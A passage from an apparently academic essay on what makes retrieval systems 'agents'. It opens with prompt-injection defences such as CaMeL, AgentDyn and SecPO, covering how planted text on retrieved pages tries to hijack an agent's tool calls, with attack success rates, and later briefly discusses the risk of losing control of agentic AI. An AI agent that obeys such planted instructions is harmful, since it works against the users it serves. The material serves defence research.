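Planted text on the first page could make the reader return a false name, and the code would then search for that name and probably give a wrong answer. But the code would still make only two searches. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning the system can make only the tool calls that a plan based on trusted information allows. CaMeL can also track where each piece of data came from and block a call that breaks a rule, such as one that would send private data to somebody without permission to read it.

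The protection covers one agent at a time. If one agent passes retrieved text to another as part of its instructions, the second agent will treat that text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and data between agents separately. In their tests of a multi-agent system, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The arrangement reduced the number of tasks completed, but less with stronger models.

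### The cost in completed tasks

A fixed plan prevents planted text from changing the program's steps, but the program also cannot adjust them in response to legitimate evidence, so the program above could not recover from finding only Farrington.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured the drawbacks of this. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds. Each task also includes a harmless instruction from a third party that the agent needs to follow, such as a request to log in. The table shows results with GPT-4o.

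| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, an initial plan that can change after a check | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the other three models in the main comparison, although two of them completed 51.7% and 60.0% without a defence. This result is extreme because the researchers chose only tasks that a fixed plan could not handle. In AgentDojo, an older and widely used test, they found that only 6 of 97 tasks need a change of plan, so a fixed plan loses little there. Neither test measures how often ordinary users' requests need one. In question answering, how much a fixed plan loses depends on how often the first results mislead,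 and it would lose nothing on the basketball question.

Adding branches to a fixed plan can recover part of the loss. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes out in advance what to do in every situation it expects on the screen. The system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on a set of computer tasks. But an attacker who can change what the screen shows may still influence which branch runs. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, add that nobody can list every situation beforehand. When a program fails a test, for instance, the next step depends on the error log, and each repair can produce a new error.

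### Defences that keep replanning

Xiang and colleagues propose letting the plan change but restricting what can change it. The model that approves a new step sees a short structured description of the change, not the web page that prompted it. They accept that this gives no complete guarantee and propose that a person settle doubtful cases.

Another approach is to train the model to ignore planted instructions, without changing the loop. Qwen3.6-27B, trained with the method in *SecPO* (2026), completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, the same number as without the training. In one task, it found that a pair of shoes the user had bought was rated below the user's minimum, so it searched for a better pair within the budget and ordered it. The training made attacks succeed much less often, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' objection still applies, because a trained model can fail on an attack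 unlike those in its training.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) instead hides the untrusted parts of a page from the model, which can then run an ordinary ReAct loop. This works better for tasks like changing a website setting than for research, where the untrusted text is usually the evidence.

A defence can be judged by how much supervision an agent needs, as well as by how many tasks it completes. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that agents with defences built into the system complete fewer tasks and use more tokens. But they argue that these defences also let an agent take more consequential steps without a person approving each one. If so, a designer who restricts the model's choices can end up with a system that needs less supervision.

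## The claim that choosing the next step makes a system an agent

Developers commonly call a system an agent if its model chooses the next step. By that definition, the restrictions that protect CaMeL from planted text also make it less of an agent.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, gives a widely cited version of the definition. It distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance sets the path through the model calls and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools as it goes. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems".

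Tang and colleagues apply the same idea to search. For them, whether a system is agentic depends on who makes the decisions, regardless of how many rounds, components or tools it has. A designer's rule for repeating a loop determines only whether to continue, whereas in agentic RAG the model decides both whether to continue and what to do next. They also require that the model be able to adjust its search path based on what it has found so far, which excludes a model that writes all its queries in advance. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on the Hugging Face website, similarly classes a plan that the system carries out unchanged as an AI-written workflow. If the model can revise the plan during the run, the system moves closer to being an agent.

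Some notation makes the claim more precise. Let u be the text that the model writes after reading the memory M, and let g be the part of the designer's code that turns this text into a step:

next step = g(u).

A system that searches once takes the same kinds of steps in the same order whatever the model writes. IRCoT searches again unless the model's output contains "answer is". ReAct takes whichever action the model's output names. Under this claim, a system is an agent if the model decides both whether to continue and what to do next, and if its output depends on what earlier steps returned.

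Mishra and colleagues list four properties that an agentic RAG system must have. Applying them to two of the loops shows how much this definition depends on the system choosing its next step.

| Property | IRCoT | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| The model's policy runs the loop | No, the code searches after every sentence until one contains "answer is" | Yes |
| The system forms its queries during the run, using its memory | Yes | Yes |
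| Search is an action the model can call | No, the code calls it | Yes |
| The memory lasts through the whole loop | Yes | Yes |

Both systems form queries as they go and keep a memory, and they differ only on the two properties that concern control. Mishra and colleagues promise necessary and sufficient conditions but then call these four only necessary, so whether having all four is enough remains open.

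### Degrees of control

In a second version of the claim, agency comes in degrees. *What are agents?*, from Hugging Face's documentation for its agent software, defines a system's level of agency as the model's influence on the program's workflow. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier form of this scale and adds a column for who is in control. At the router level, people control how each function works and the system controls when it runs, while at the multi-step agent level people control only which functions exist.

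Applied to search systems, the levels look roughly like this.

| Level | What the model's output controls | A search system that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the order of steps | One search, then an answer |
| Router | Which prepared path runs | Adaptive-RAG |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what input | A model that picks one search tool and writes one query |
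| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue and what to do next | ReAct, Search-R1 |
| Code-writing agent | New code, which the system then runs | CaMeL, on a literal reading |

The last row shows a weakness in the scale. CaMeL's planning model can express a lot in one choice because it writes a whole program, but it does so before the system has read anything. Mitchell and colleagues reserve their top level for systems that can run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", which probably excludes CaMeL. Even so, a single scale cannot show both how much a model can express in one choice and how often it can choose again.

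IRCoT is also hard to classify because Hugging Face describes multi-step agents in two ways that give different results. In the short description, the model's output controls whether the program continues. IRCoT fits this description because its model can stop the program by writing "answer is". In the longer code sample on the same page, the model also chooses each action, which IRCoT's model cannot do.

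Mitchell and colleagues describe their scale as one of autonomy. Philosophers usually explain agency through intentional action and mental states, and AI systems are not known to have mental states of that kind. A high level on the autonomy scale therefore means that people have handed over a lot of control, not that the system acts on its own account. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) lists control by a language model as only one of several things that lead people to call a system more agentic, along with a complex environment and little user supervision.

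### Arguments for the claim

Choosing the next step distinguishes agents from other systems better than repeated searching or feedback does. If repeated searching were enough, Iter-RetGen would be an agent, even though it runs the same number of rounds on every question. If feedback were enough, IRCoT would be one, even though its code responds to every unfinished answer with another search. Neither system chooses its next step, but ReAct does. This will not persuade someone who already thinks Iter-RetGen is an agent, but the difference is real, because ReAct can take a step that nobody scheduled, such as dropping Wallace Farrington to look for another governor.

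The claim also corresponds to whether the designer could have specified the steps in advance. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or code a fixed path. Hugging Face gives the example of a surfing-trip website. If customers only want information or a salesperson, the developer can prepare a search bar and a contact form. But a customer might write that a forgotten passport may delay them from Monday to Wednesday, and ask whether they could still surf on Tuesday morning, with cancellation insurance. Neither the search bar nor the contact form can handle this request, because answering it requires weather forecasts, travel distances, staff schedules and company documents.

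Questions differ in the same way. A fixed sequence of steps is enough for the basketball question, and for the Hawaii question too if the first search finds Lingle's name. But if the search finds Farrington, a fixed rule helps only if the designer foresaw that a territory and a state could each have a sixth governor. Developers sometimes give a model control over a job whose steps they already know, as the engineer at Imprint did with the code changes, so a model's control doesn't always mean the steps were unpredictable.

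A third, practical advantage is that people can check control flow by reading a system's code, without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, had three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for agents. In two applications the developer had fixed the flow of steps, in five it could vary up to a limit, and in three it had no set end. The raters' agreement on this was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was the highest of the five features they scored. Agreement on the range of actions a system could take was only 0.30. Ten applications is a small sample, but the result suggests that people can apply the criterion consistently.

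### A designer's rule could do the same thing

Suppose a designer notices the mix-up over Farrington and adds a rule to IRCoT. If a page describes a territorial governor, the code discards it and searches for a list of state governors. On the Hawaii question, the system now changes course much as the ReAct model did. In principle, a designer could go further and write a rule h such that

h(M) = g(u)

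for every memory M, at least if the model always writes the same text for the same memory. Nobody watching the searches could tell the two systems apart. The claim would then call one an agent and the other a workflow purely because of where somebody wrote the decision down.

Microsoft lets developers wrap a workflow so that it looks like an agent, and programs that call it need not know which they are using. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from workflows by a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. This definition does not depend on who wrote the decision. They say that chess engines and rule-based automation also have such loops, although in the language-model agents they study, the model does the planning. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally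 that whether a system has agency depends on commitments people make beforehand. One such commitment could be to count the designer's code as part of the system, which would make the code's choices the system's own.

The best reply is that the added rule matches the model only where the designer foresaw the problem. The rule doesn't handle a page about an acting governor or a governor in a novel. Two systems can behave alike and still work very differently inside. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that agency should be judged by a system's capacity to act under different conditions as well as by its observed behaviour.

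Matching the model under all conditions would be a huge task. The crudest method is a table with an action for every input. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that such a table is infeasible in any complex setting and can only interpolate naively for new inputs. Lewis and colleagues' collection has 21 million passages, so if each search returned only one, a table for a single question would need 21 million rows to cover the first result and about 440 trillion to cover the first two. A good rule is far shorter than a table. "Search for the name on the latest page" handles many questions in one line, and for those questions the objection is right that the model's control adds little.

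El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, tested the limits of such rules. Their system turns recordings of agents at work into mostly fixed programs. For one task, requesting money through the payment app Venmo, it reduced 34 recorded calls to 11 and passed 15 of 21 tests on held-out cases. The other six cases needed a branch that never occurred in the recordings, and the program escalated them instead of acting. For another task, involving Spotify and the to-do list app Todoist, the system produced no program because the recordings left it unclear how to take an irreversible step.

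Much of what an agent does can be written as a script afterwards, except its responses to situations nobody has recorded. A rule that also covered those situations would have to be about as flexible as the model, and it would be odd to deny that the system was an agent just because a person wrote the rule. The objection succeeds against the claim as a strict definition. In practice, though, designers do not write such rules, so whether the model or hand-written code makes the decision is still good evidence of whether anybody settled it in advance.

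### Searching or stopping may be too small a choice

Ferrazzi and colleagues compared a pipeline with an agent that could only search or answer. They left out planning and extra tools because these would have made the comparison unfair. They still describe agentic RAG as a system in which the model takes control of the workflow. With a limit of eight searches, an agent like theirs has nine possible sequences of steps, the same number as IRCoT. It is hard to see why this system should count as an agent and IRCoT as a workflow.

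One of Anthropic's examples strengthens the objection. It is a workflow in which one model produces a result and another evaluates it in a loop. Anthropic recommends this loop for complex searches, where the evaluator decides whether more searching is worthwhile. Anthropic does not call this system an agent, even though a model controls when the search stops.

A defender can reply that choosing to search also means writing a query. Writing the query is a large part of the choice, and it mattered in Ferrazzi and colleagues' tests, where the agent's biggest lead over the pipeline came from its queries on NQ. IRCoT's model also writes the words of its queries, but unlike the two-action agent, it cannot write a query separately from its reasoning.

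The reply keeps the two-action system an agent, but it changes the claim. That system now differs from IRCoT mainly in its freedom over the query, rather than its freedom to choose the next step. A defender could also argue that small choices have always been enough. Under the traditional definition in AI, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and *AI Agents That Matter* points out that a thermostat would qualify. But that definition would also make IRCoT an agent, along with nearly everything else.

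The graded version of the claim works better. Under it, the two-action agent has a little agency, a ReAct system with several tools has more, and a system that can write new tools has more still. But it doesn't specify how much control makes a system an agent, so anyone who wants a yes or no answer has to choose a threshold. Anthropic seems to choose a different one from Ferrazzi and colleagues.

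### A model may never use its control

The smaller of the two released Search-R1 models could search at any time, but on at least 96% of HotpotQA questions it did not. The larger model searched often, yet Cihon and colleagues' method, which relies on reading a system's code, would put both at the same level. They acknowledge that the method cannot capture adaptive behaviour that appears only when a system runs. Being able to choose seems to make no difference if a model always does the same thing.

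Defenders of the claim can answer that a system can have an ability without using it, just as a person who stays in an unlocked room all day could still have left. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* makes the related point that outside factors can keep a system from acting as it otherwise could. Here the outside factor might be the questions, since the same small model did once search at length on an open-ended research question.

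This answer works only if the model would have behaved differently under some condition that could arise. The designer's code, g, lets the model choose but does not guarantee that the choice responds to anything. That depends on u, the text the model writes. If a model wrote the same command after every possible result, a line of code that issued the command could replace it without changing anything.

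The claim needs an added condition, that the model's choices vary with what it finds. Researchers can test for this by changing what a search returns. In the *DeepStress* study, bad documents affected GPT-5-nano's effort but not AutoRefine's, yet a definition based on the code alone treats the two systems alike. Tang and colleagues' wording comes close to the added condition, but it requires only that the model *can* adjust its path.

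### The designer may have made the choice already

Designers influence a model's choices even when the code does not fix the order of steps. They write its instructions, pick its examples and reward some runs over others. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes a model that learns a whole routine in training and then reproduces it. The workflow is stored in the model's parameters rather than in the code, but the designer still supplied it.

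In Self-RAG, for example, the model's choice of when to search largely reproduces the judgement GPT-4 would have made. Asai and colleagues showed GPT-4 sample tasks and asked whether finding documents on the web would help produce a better response. They collected between 4,000 and 20,000 judgements for each kind of marker the model would learn to produce, including the one that triggers a search, and trained a separate model, the critic, to imitate them. The critic matched GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of marker. It then added markers to about 150,000 training examples, from which the final model learned.

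A defender can accept all of this and still hold that the model makes the choice. Training fixes how a model tends to respond, but not what it will find. The people who trained Self-RAG, for example, didn't decide whether it should search after a sentence about Linda Lingle. The objection would also apply to people, whose upbringing and schooling shape how they choose, yet we don't usually conclude that their teachers made the choices.

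The strength of this reply depends on how specific the designer was. The instructions for Search-R1 include no recommended strategy. At the other extreme, a designer could prompt a model to search for the office-holder, then search for that person's name, then answer. If the model follows those instructions, the designer has written a workflow in English instead of Python. But someone reading the code would see a model free to choose any action and would call the system an agent.

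Here a model does what a script would do, which reverses the Farrington rule, where a designer's code did what a flexible model would do. The important question in both cases is whether somebody settled the response before the run began. Whether code or a model produced the response is only a rough guide to the answer.

### Self-RAG as the hard case

Researchers disagree about whether Self-RAG counts as agentic. Ferrazzi and colleagues list it under "Enhanced" RAG, their term for a basic pipeline with extra steps. Liang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2*, put it under "predefined reasoning", where the system follows a fixed control pipeline, and not under "agentic reasoning", where the model runs the search. Yet they say the model can decide partway through an answer to fetch more information. They also treat both categories as branches of agentic RAG,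 so they still count Self-RAG as agentic in a broad sense.

Tang and colleagues call Self-RAG an early step toward agentic retrieval because it moves part of the control from the pipeline to the model. *RAGSmith* (2025), a paper on finding good combinations of RAG methods, goes further, discussing Self-RAG under agentic control and saying that systems in which a prompted model can call a search tool are "structurally close" to Self-RAG.

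Mishra and colleagues include Self-RAG in their taxonomy of agentic RAG as an example of "reflective refinement". This is weak evidence that they consider it an agent, because the taxonomy also includes the original RAG system, which searches only once. Including Self-RAG also fits poorly with their distinction between agentic RAG and "active" RAG, such as FLARE, because Self-RAG, like FLARE, can use a probability threshold to trigger a search.

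Separating the decisions the model makes from those the code makes explains much of the disagreement. The model can request a search, rate the results and end the answer, but the code forms every query and determines what happens after a search, so the model cannot reword a failed query or switch to a different source. If a search about Hawaii's sixth governor returned only a passage about Farrington, the model could mark it irrelevant but could not write a query for a list of state governors.

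On the graded scale, Self-RAG is a router that runs again before every sentence. Its model has more control than Adaptive-RAG's classifier, which chooses once, but less than ReAct's model. Self-RAG falls short of the stricter version of the claim because its model chooses whether to search but has little control over what the next step is. Tang and colleagues' phrase "early step" describes it well.

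Even the choice of whether to search depends on the settings. In most of Asai and colleagues' tests, the system searched whenever the probability of the search marker exceeded a threshold, which they set at 0.2 to encourage searching. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.25 and "no" 0.75, the code would still search.

The Self-RAG paper sets the threshold to 0 for ALCE, a set of tests in which answers need citations. Any probability above zero then triggers retrieval, so the system in effect retrieves for every sentence. In those runs, Self-RAG had no more control over when to retrieve than IRCoT has, and Ferrazzi and colleagues' label fits. If the code follows the marker that the model writes, Tang and colleagues' description fits better. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so a single label for Self-RAG leaves out the setting that determines how much the model controls.

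## Other tests of agency applied to the same systems

Some researchers and philosophers who study agency in general ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Others ask whether it pursues a goal, whether it keeps its own behaviour on course, or how it came to behave as it does. They rarely define agency by control over the next step. Five systems are enough to show where these tests give different results from the control-flow test: the single search, the list of queries written in advance, IRCoT, ReAct with a prompted model, and Search-R1.

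### Adapting to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change it if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

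The main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that finds this out and starts choosing left passes the test.

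Kenton and colleagues make "finds this out" precise by imagining that the mouse is put on the ice repeatedly. If the change lasts, the mouse can learn a new rule. Changing a single trial after the mouse has settled on its rule does not test adaptation, because the mouse cannot know about the change.

For a search system, each question is one trial. When ReAct's model reads about Farrington and then looks for another governor, it is still following the same policy, because the policy already gives an action for every possible memory. The test therefore concerns learning across runs, which for most trained systems means retraining. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy together with its reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the frozen policy generally is not.

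Suppose a search engine changes so that it finds useful passages only for queries worded as full questions. If developers retrained Search-R1 with this engine, runs that used such queries would earn more reward, and the model would learn to write them. Without retraining, the released model would start each new question by wording its queries as it did before. It might reword a query after a bad result, but it would not retain that change for the next question.

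A language model may not need retraining to adapt to a new search engine, because developers can describe the engine in the model's instructions. Kenton and colleagues count people as clear examples of agents partly because it is easy to tell a person that an action's consequences have changed. If a frozen model reads such a description and starts writing full questions, it seems to have adapted in much the same way. A critic could reply that the instructions are just another input to an unchanged policy.

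The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. A thermostat will not adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the thermostat and the process that created it to be an agent when taken together. By that reasoning, if developers count as part of the system, all five search systems pass, including the single search.

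Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which can mislabel a variable as a decision if the researcher leaves out the real one. If a diagram of IRCoT included the query but omitted the model's sentence, the query could look like a decision, even though the code only copies it from that sentence.

### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

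- Underspecification: the system can achieve a goal without detailed instructions for doing so.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if somebody designed or trained it for a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

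In their example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine has to write the queries, read the papers and follow up the references. WebGPT can do some of this from the topic alone, so it has more agency. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, uses the same four characteristics.

The five search systems hardly differ in directness of impact, since all of them only read documents and give a person an answer. Search-R1 is the most goal-directed because its training rewarded a measurable objective, exact match. IRCoT does better on these tests than on the control-flow test because its later queries depend on its earlier ones, which gives it a little of the fourth characteristic even though a rule schedules every search.

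One objection is that calling software an agent distracts from the people responsible for it. Chan and colleagues answer that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so an agent's involvement does not excuse whoever put it to work. A harder problem for comparing systems is that the list does not weight its items, so it cannot rank a system that plans well but affects nothing against one that acts directly without planning.

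### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify one of these characteristics in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

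Suppose a system has made one search on the Hawaii question. It can now search either for the person named on the page or for a list of state governors. Half the time the page names Lingle, and the name is the better search. The other half it names Farrington, and the list is better. The supposed goal is to find the right governor's party, worth +1 for success and −1 for failure. Someone who assumes that goal predicts the better search with probability

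q = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β stands for how competently the system pursues the goal. Among all policies with the same success rate, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the competence. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln(predicted probability of the actual choice)] − ln(1/n),

where n is the number of options, here 2. If the system picks the better search 80% of the time, the best prediction sets q to 0.8. The score is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.69 = 0.19.

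| Behaviour | MEG |
|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0 |
| Always searches for the name on the page | 0 |
| Picks the better search 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always picks the better search | 0.69 |
| Always picks the worse search | 0.69 |

Consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, which explains the surprising result in the last row. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could distinguish failure from success.

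Suppose the page names the right governor 80% of the time. A system that always searches for that name is then right 80% of the time and also scores 0.19. The measure uses only behaviour, so a one-line rule gets the same score as a model that considers each page and is right equally often. IRCoT can therefore match ReAct on this measure.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal in a test on a small grid, the best policy's score for that goal fell. Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that a system was aiming at it. For example, if almost any query would find Lingle's party, we could infer little about the system's goals from its success.

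The main objection, which MacDermott and colleagues raise themselves, is that the researcher has to choose what to measure. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. A low score may mean only that the researcher tested the wrong goal.

### Removing the goal

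In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want to build a useful AI system that is not an agent. They identify three ingredients of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of things a system can do in the world). They argue that people risk losing control of an AI system only if it has all three.

The proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence of an agent. It takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. The design removes goal-directedness by training the system to estimate probabilities without preferring any outcome, and reduces its affordances by allowing it to do nothing else. The system keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same result.

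A developer could ask this system how likely it is that Hawaii's sixth governor was a Republican. If it lacked the evidence, it would give an uncertain probability and stop. But the developer could also write a loop that queries the system for the search most likely to reveal the governor's party, runs that search, adds the result to the next query and repeats.

Bengio and colleagues warn that very similar arrangements could turn their system into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have other software carry out the answers, or could feed its outputs and new observations back into later queries. A search loop therefore restores a goal, a memory and an affordance, although the affordance is very limited if the loop can only read a public collection.

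On this account, a loop that feeds a model's output back into it brings back some agency, even if the model never chooses the next step. IRCoT's rule-driven loop feeds back the model's text and the new passages, so it brings back some agency too.

The proposal does include one loop, for scientific research. The system suggests experiments that would reduce its uncertainty, people carry them out or simulate them, and the results become new data. Bengio and colleagues recommend using the system itself to screen out dangerous experiments. The nearest equivalent would be a search loop in which a person approved every query.

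One objection is that answers alone can affect the world. A published election forecast might change how people vote, and if several forecasts would each come true once published, a system could pick the result by choosing which forecast to give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for the probability assuming the answer will have no influence. This works better for forecasts than for ordinary advice, which is useful only if somebody acts on it.

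### Guidance

People often act without making any choices, although control over the next step suggests a series of them. Harry Frankfurt's *The problem of action* (1978) describes a driver who coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction. Gravity alone moves the car, but the driver is still driving because they are ready to brake or steer if needed.

As Carter explains the account, behaviour is purposive when adjustments would compensate for anything that interfered with its course. It is an action only if the agent also guides it. The widening of a person's pupils as the light fades is purposive, but it is not an action because the person does not guide it.

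On this view, a model that answers after one good search can be guiding its search, provided it would have searched again after a bad one. The smaller Search-R1 model probably does not meet this condition. It could search at any time but almost never did, even though it is unlikely to have known most of the answers and so had good reason to search.

IRCoT is harder to judge. It bases its next query on whatever name the last passage supplied, which is a kind of adjustment, but it cannot reject Farrington and try another route. Its adjustments seem closer to the pupil's than the driver's. Confirming this would require knowing whether an agent is doing the guiding, which the test was meant to establish.

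Di Nucci argues in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that the guidance account conflicts with an example Frankfurt published in 1969. A person acts for their own reasons while someone else stands by, ready to force them if they waver. The first person could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt holds them responsible. If action requires the power to intervene in one's own behavior, it is unclear that this person acted at all. A search system could face the same problem. Suppose a monitor would force a search for Lingle if the model tried anything else, but the model searches for Lingle on its own and the monitor does nothing. Under the guidance account, the search might still not count as the model's action because of the monitor.

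### Learning as the source of behaviour

The philosopher Fred Dretske asked whether a system behaves as it does because of what it has learned or because of what its designer wanted. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) sets out Dretske's conditions. An internal state must correspond to some feature of the environment, the system must learn to behave in a certain way when in that state, and the correspondence must be part of the reason it learns to do so.

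A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system registers one, so its pecking is an action. A thermostat also has an internal state, which corresponds to the temperature, but its switching is not an action because its maker connected that state to the heater.

Dretske's test gives different results for different parts of the same system. IRCoT searches after each sentence because its designers wrote that rule, while the words of the query come from what the model learned. Even the single search in Lewis and colleagues' system passes in one respect. Learning helps explain which passages it selects, because training adjusted the retriever to favour passages that made correct answers more likely.

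Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, meets them because it learned to label a picture "panda" when its internal state corresponded to pandas, yet it doesn't pursue anything. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must account for how an output affects later inputs and promote success over a whole episode.

In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs usually affect what it sees next, and its reward depends on the results. Search-R1's queries, for example, determine what it reads next, and it is rewarded based on its final answer. When a model is trained to predict the next word, its predictions don't affect the text it sees next. Butlin concludes that language models with only this training are not agents, and gives PaLM, the main model in the original ReAct tests, as one example.

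The test depends on how a system was trained, so present behaviour cannot settle whether the system is an agent. Butlin accepts that a system trained to imitate a reinforcement learning agent would not itself be an agent. The smaller PaLM models that Yao and colleagues trained on 3,000 successful ReAct runs would fail the test for the same reason. It is hard to accept that only one of two models is an agent if both respond identically to every search result, including results that were in neither model's training data.

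### The five systems compared

The verdicts below are inferred from the definitions, assuming that the models are frozen after training and that those in the first four systems had no reinforcement learning. The MEG row covers only the choice of a search after the first results arrive.

| Test | Single search | Queries in advance | IRCoT | Prompted ReAct | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the next step | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
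| Adaptation, model not told of the change (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Adaptation, model told of the change | No | Yes | In wording only | Yes | Probably |
| Four characteristics (Chan and colleagues) | Least | Little | Some | More | Most |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Zero | Zero | Can be positive | Can be positive | Can be positive |
| Three ingredients (Bengio and colleagues) | Little | Little | Some | More | More |
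| Guidance (Frankfurt) | No | No | Doubtful | If it would correct its course | Smaller model apparently not |
| What learning explains (Dretske) | Choice of passages | Wording of queries | Wording of queries | Next step, with help from examples | Next step |
| Learning from later effects (Butlin) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The system that writes its queries in advance fails the control-flow test because no result can change its searches. It can still pass the adaptation test, since a model that knows about a lasting change to the search engine can write a better list without feedback during the run. The system's MEG is zero because the table measures the choice of next step, and the system has only one possible next step (n = 1). The original list of queries could still score well if it tended to find the right pages.

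IRCoT partly meets the criteria of Chan and colleagues and of Bengio and colleagues because its searches build on one another. Its MEG can be as high as ReAct's because MEG is calculated for the code and the model as one system. Denying that IRCoT is an agent therefore requires explaining why it matters that a person wrote its search rule. On Dretske's account, it matters because the rule expresses the designer's purposes rather than anything the system learned.

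Prompted ReAct passes the control-flow test because PaLM chooses each step in the loop, but it fails Butlin's test because PaLM's training never rewarded it for choosing steps that led to better ones later. Whether the tests disagree depends on the model as well as the loop, since a model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools could pass both in the same ReAct loop.

Search-R1 comes closest to passing all the tests, and its main failure is in adapting to changes it hasn't been told about. Kenton and colleagues would attribute the agency to the training process, because it would produce a different policy for a different search engine. Butlin holds that the released model still acts, because its past learning continues to explain its searches after the learning has stopped. Both can agree that if the engine changes, the model will keep searching in the ways that worked on the old one.
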